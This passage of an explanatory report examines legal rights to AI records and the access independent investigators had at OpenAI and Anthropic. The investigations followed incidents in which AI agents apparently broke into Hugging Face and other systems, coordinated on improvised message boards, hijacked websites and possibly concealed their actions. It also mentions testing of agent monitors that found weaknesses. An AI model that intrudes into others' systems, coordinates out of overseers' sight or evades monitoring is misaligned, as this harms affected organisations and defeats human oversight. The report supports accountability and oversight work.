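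If a crash like the one in Florida happened in Austria with a car first sold in 2027, the manufacturer would gain little by saying it could not find the data, because the court could treat that as a failure to disclose. The victims would still need evidence to make their claim plausible, but skid marks and a witness might be enough.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so the loan applicant cannot use it.

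| Legal tool | Refused loan | Victim of a car crash |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Credit Directive | Explanation and human review | None |
| Copy of personal data under the GDPR | Should include the false rent figure | Only data that relate to the victim |
| Explanation under the GDPR | Yes, if the decision counts as automated | Unlikely to apply |
| Article 86 of the AI Act | Probably from December 2027 | Unlikely, since driving software is not a listed use |
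| Product Liability Directive | No | Disclosure, and a presumed defect if the company refuses |

The privacy rights are therefore most useful in the loan case, and the disclosure rule is most useful in the crash case. Someone who loses €20,000 because an AI agent gives bad financial advice may not be covered by either, and would then have to rely on her contract or on ordinary negligence law.

### The proposed US rule on machine evidence

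If the applicant lived in Ohio, federal law would require the lender to keep her application for 25 months and, if it had not already given her its specific reasons, to do so on request. A reason such as "excessive obligations in relation to income" might lead her to check the rent figure.

Suppose a rejected loan applicant sues, and the lender offers its AI agent's analysis as proof that she could not have afforded the loan. A human expert giving that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires that the opinion help the court, rest on sufficient facts, and apply reliable methods reliably. Because software does not testify, the lender might be able to present the analysis without meeting these conditions.

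A proposed Rule 707 would apply the same conditions to machine output offered without an expert witness, if a human giving the same evidence would have to meet them. The draft quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* exempts the output of "basic scientific instruments". An analysis that counted the rent twice might fail these conditions because it lacked a sound factual basis. But the rule might not apply if the lender used the analysis only to show why it had refused her, and did not ask the court to believe it.

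Some critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that US courts can already admit such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right, so leaving the rules alone would not keep it out. NACDL (2026), the national association of criminal defence lawyers, warns that the witness who presents a system's output may know little about how its makers built or tested it, which leaves the defence to expose the system's weaknesses.

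In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away. The committee responsible had decided that month not to advance it, after public comments closed in February. In June, the committee above it sent the draft back for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-generated evidence challenges the federal rules*. The drafters planned to meet technical experts and practitioners on 15 October, according to LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026). Even if adopted, the rule would not help anyone obtain a log, since it governs only the evidence that a party chooses to present.

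### What a real challenge needs

The loan applicant would need six things to challenge the refusal, and each of these laws provides only some of them. If each were available in 80% of cases, independently of the others, the applicant would have all six in only about 26% of cases (0.8⁶).

A person assessed by a bank's AI agent has to know that AI was involved before she can challenge its record. The bank's notice would help her more if it also gave the session number for her assessment.

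The applicant also needs *standing*, the legal right to bring the complaint, which she has because the data are about her. Someone harmed by another person's chatbot may have a right to compensation but no right of access to that person's account, so they would have to ask a court for the records.

A person challenging an AI system's loan decision should use her first letter to ask for the records to be preserved, before she argues about the loan itself, because the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before she finds the mistake. She then needs access to the relevant records. National Law Review notes that a party in US litigation can use a subpoena to seek AI records from an outside provider. That provider can be a company she is not suing, but she first has to know which one to name.

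Expert help is expensive, so people may turn to a chatbot for help with their case, but their chats can become evidence for the other side. In *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 case described in National Law Review, a court refused to treat a defendant's AI chats as confidential legal communications, partly because the provider could share them with third parties. A consumer group or charity is a safer source of help. Under the GDPR, a person can authorise a suitable non-profit organisation to complain on their behalf, and a group that handles many similar refusals might recognise a pattern that individual applicants would miss.

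Finally, she needs a *forum* that can act on what it finds. A data protection authority can order the bank to provide her data and correct the rent figure, but it can't order the bank to lend her €12,000. A court might award compensation if she proves that the breach caused her a loss. A reviewer at the bank who can see the extracted figures and reverse the refusal may help her more than either, as long as she can still complain to the authority if the reviewer just repeats what the agent wrote.

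## Do independent investigators get enough access?

Researchers whom an AI company invites in can see far more than a rejected loan applicant, who can at best see her own record. In 2026 METR, the evaluation organisation that examined the Hugging Face intrusion, worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic, where it read internal data and questioned staff. This access was enough to establish much of what had happened. But OpenAI decided which questions METR could investigate, and in METR's two most detailed reports the company concerned could remove any non-public information before publication.

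### What OpenAI allowed

METR and Redwood Research reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company announced that its models were involved. The agreement gave them two days on the premises, and two further invitations extended this to six. The investigators took no payment apart from free computing for the analysis. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public.

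Wijk and colleagues had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, what instructions they had received and whether they had tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI requested one of the seven, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes.

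OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model first gained administrator access to the package server on the first date, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. These dates are sensible for a study of the attack, but agents had been using improvised message boards since May and went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the period, but none of the seven questions covered whether staff should have acted on them. The investigators could therefore explain how the attack unfolded, but not whether OpenAI could have prevented it.

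The day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for what such investigations need. It recommends that companies track incidents in which agents defy their users' or developers' intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access METR wants, which is more than it received.

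| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5% of the agents, but not the research model that made up the rest |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, some with gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
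| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

Not having the research model was probably the most serious limit, because nobody could replay the agents' decisions without it. Replays can change the findings, as when Anthropic replayed its own incidents and then withdrew part of its first account. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and that its own researchers could not use it either. That is a reasonable precaution with a model that has just led an attack, but the encrypted model still exists, so OpenAI could in principle restore it in an isolated environment for an outside team.

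OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning the investigators could quote publicly. Their private report to the company contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased others and marked where they had done so. The limit affects readers more than it affected the investigators, who had seen the originals. If a paraphrase makes a hesitant agent sound determined, readers can't check it against the original and correct it.

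The company also influenced how fast the team could work. It first limited the analysis software to 40 million tokens a minute, and by the third visit it had raised the limit to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens, reading all 1,300 once would take about 98 minutes at the first limit and 10 at the last. In a six-day investigation, reading speed limits how many ideas a team can test.

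### Can a guest write a critical report?

Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had been forthcoming and had set a strong precedent by bringing outsiders into a live investigation. They also wrote that, except where the text said otherwise, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. One of the marked gaps concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model, which bears on the excluded question of where the behaviour came from.

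A footnote in the same report is more troubling. The investigators wrote that they were aware a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive findings. The disclosure was honest, and the report contains plenty that is embarrassing for OpenAI, but readers cannot tell which passages the investigators softened or left out.

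According to CNA, researchers and evaluators had worried that the leading companies could influence independent reviews too much by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information. This could happen even if everyone is honest, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the reviewers back, and the reviewers know this while they are writing.

Money is a smaller problem. METR is funded by donations and does not charge the companies, although it accepts free use of their models. In August, METR reported that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. It could lose a company's favour and keep its funding, but it would have no other source for that company's transcripts.

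### Three arrangements at Anthropic

METR had three separate arrangements with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. One was a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and another was an investigation of Claude's four hacking incidents. In October, Anthropic also gave METR staff continuing access to the company.

| Work | Access | What the company could remove | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
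| Study of research speed | 12 August to 29 October; internal data and about 15 interviews | Any non-public information | Report published on 5 November |
| Investigation of the hacking incidents | Agreement announced on 9 September, for an initial eight weeks | Not stated in the news reports | No report in METR's list of publications on 23 November |
| Continuing assessments | Announced on 15 October; six METR employees | Limited categories, such as customer data | No report known to have appeared under these terms |

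The agreement on the incidents was broader than OpenAI's in at least one respect. CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that METR would receive transcripts from outside the incident period, and that employees could share confidential information with it. Transcripts from other periods would help METR judge whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, a question OpenAI's terms had excluded. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that both sides could agree to extend the eight weeks.

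Those eight weeks would have ended in early November if the work began when Anthropic announced it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* makes clear that the report METR published on 5 November was a different one. On 5 December, METR's home page, which features only a selection of its work, showed no report on the incidents. The delay is not suspicious in itself, since METR had said that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

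The October terms go further. Anthropic gave the six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, and encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. METR can publish assessments of the company's risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in limited categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* adds that METR may describe redacted material without revealing it and say publicly whether it agrees with the redactions.

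METR is so far the only organisation with this level of access. Anthropic has set up two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, still need its permission to publish. Evaluators described as "independent" can therefore work under very different terms at the same company, so readers have to check the terms behind each report.

### The report with its best evidence removed

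The November report concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. METR had seen results from unreleased models, figures on training and computing, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that it then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

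METR could say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the missing material. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the evidence, and other experts who might have read it differently cannot see it.

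ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. The second reason is serious, because it makes little sense to warn about rapid progress while publishing instructions for it. But it does not explain why another outside body, bound to secrecy, could not check the full version.

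McCandlish also said that the study had begun well before the embedded-evaluator arrangement and was separate from it. The November redactions therefore do not show that Anthropic broke its October promise. Under the October terms, the company might have found it harder to justify removing so much, because evidence about the causes of faster research does not clearly fit the listed categories. The first critical report under those terms will be a better test of them than the announcement was.

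Six people can also read only a small part of the records they are allowed to see. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues that they cannot audit a whole frontier developer, and that large banks have bigger teams of resident examiners. Krell's company sells security services, but the number of transcripts supports his argument. Anthropic's search for further incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. Six people who each read one a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 670 years to read them all. The researchers will have to rely on software to select what they read, probably Anthropic's own models unless their terms let them use another developer's.

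### What an air accident investigator can do

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate a crash without the airline's invitation. It can enter the site, inspect records, and issue subpoenas for documents and testimony, which a court can enforce. The airline must preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and related records until the board takes custody of them or releases them. The board then writes and publishes its own report.

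| Power | NTSB after an airline crash | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic under the October terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| To compel | Subpoenas for records and witnesses | Could ask for more data and interviews | Broad access, but no reported means of forcing disclosure |
| To secure evidence | Legal duty to preserve, and the board can take custody | OpenAI kept the evidence and made the copies | No reported power to stop deletion |
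| To publish | The board decides, within limits set by law | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | No prior approval, with limited redactions |

Anthropic's October terms come closest to the NTSB's position on publication and do least to secure evidence. Securing evidence matters first, because even investigators who are free to publish can't report a transcript that the company has already deleted.

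Accident investigators also depend partly on the industry. The NTSB asks manufacturers and airlines to contribute engineers, because those engineers understand the aircraft best. The companies can suggest conclusions but don't write the report. US law forbids the board to release cockpit voice recordings, but the board publishes the relevant parts of the transcript. A board investigating AI incidents could treat users' chats similarly, reading everything but publishing only the parts that explain the incident.

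The NTSB model disadvantages people seeking compensation. They cannot use the agency's conclusions about the cause of an accident as evidence in a civil claim for damages, though they can still use much of the factual material. The rule exists partly so that companies will speak openly to investigators. If lawmakers copied it for AI, they would need to keep the transcripts and test results available to injured people, even if the investigators' conclusions were inadmissible.

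### What voluntary access has achieved

One argument for voluntary access is speed. METR and Redwood entered OpenAI while its own investigation was still running, and published within a month of their first visit. The NTSB often takes more than a year to finish a report on a major crash. OpenAI also provided raw reasoning traces and a version of its model with the cybersecurity filters turned off. The analysis would have been much harder without them, and a new public agency with no experience of such material might have asked for less.

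Invited reviewers have also criticised the companies that invited them. In May, METR (2026) judged that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the weight the company gave to a staff survey with a small sample. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR compared the public and private versions of a later risk report and found in November that the public one understated how much research was accelerating. METR employees have also spent three weeks at each company testing the systems that monitor its agents, and published accounts of new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

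These examples weaken the suspicion that invited reviewers only write what the company wants to hear, but they all come from companies that agreed to a review. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this. Outside researchers cannot ask to investigate an incident that nobody has reported, so a duty to report incidents would have to come before any right to investigate them.

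Even government testers can lose access for reasons unrelated to a company's willingness to provide it. In autumn 2026, the US government asked Anthropic, OpenAI and others to withhold new models from the UK government's AI Security Institute. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped the institute from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1 until Washington reversed its decision after lobbying by a British minister.

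### Who could demand the full record?

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed an agreement with the White House on independent evaluations, according to UA.News. UA.News does not say in its summary whether evaluators can demand records or what happens if a company refuses. Evaluating a model before release also differs from investigating after something has gone wrong, when the company may have more to hide.

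The EU has stronger formal powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, test it or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the source code. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so it would probably exclude the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never meant to release.

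In the United States, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would require developers of advanced AI to give code, training data and model weights to a federal testing programme on request. It mainly concerns testing before deployment, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. A congressional committee could act sooner by issuing a subpoena, and thezvi supports using one to obtain METR's unredacted report from Anthropic. The committee could read the report in private and decide, with expert advice, how much it could safely publish.

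LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reports that a British House of Commons committee planned to examine whether companies should have to submit models for independent testing before release, and whether they would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents. Commons committees can call for documents, but they have few practical ways to punish a foreign company that refuses.

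A law could keep the advantages of voluntary access by reserving compulsory powers for the worst cases. Companies would have to report any incident in which an agent entered another organisation's systems without permission, and preserve the transcripts, model and settings from the time of the incident. Invited researchers could begin at once. If they reported that the company had withheld something important, a public investigator could demand it. The threat of a subpoena might make voluntary terms more generous, even if the investigator seldom issued one.

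### When the developer cannot see the logs either

All these arrangements depend on the developer having the records, which it may not when a government runs the model on a secret network. In 2024, Microsoft deployed OpenAI's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies on a cloud system with no internet connection. Prompts and logs on such a network do not automatically reach the model's developer. Little is public about which records the agencies keep or for how long.

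OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commons committee that their control over a model depends on who hosts it. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI policy executive, said the company did not always control models that others made available. He was answering a question about withdrawing dangerous models and did not discuss secret networks, but the same limit can apply to logs. METR's six employees at Anthropic would learn little about an incident whose transcript exists only on a government server.

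Aviation has the same problem, since the NTSB does not normally investigate crashes of military aircraft. After a serious accident, the US Air Force usually holds a confidential safety investigation and a separate one whose report it can release. An intelligence agency could divide its AI investigations the same way, with cleared investigators reading the full logs and a second report giving the public the main facts. The agency would still be investigating itself unless the investigators answered to someone outside it, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee.
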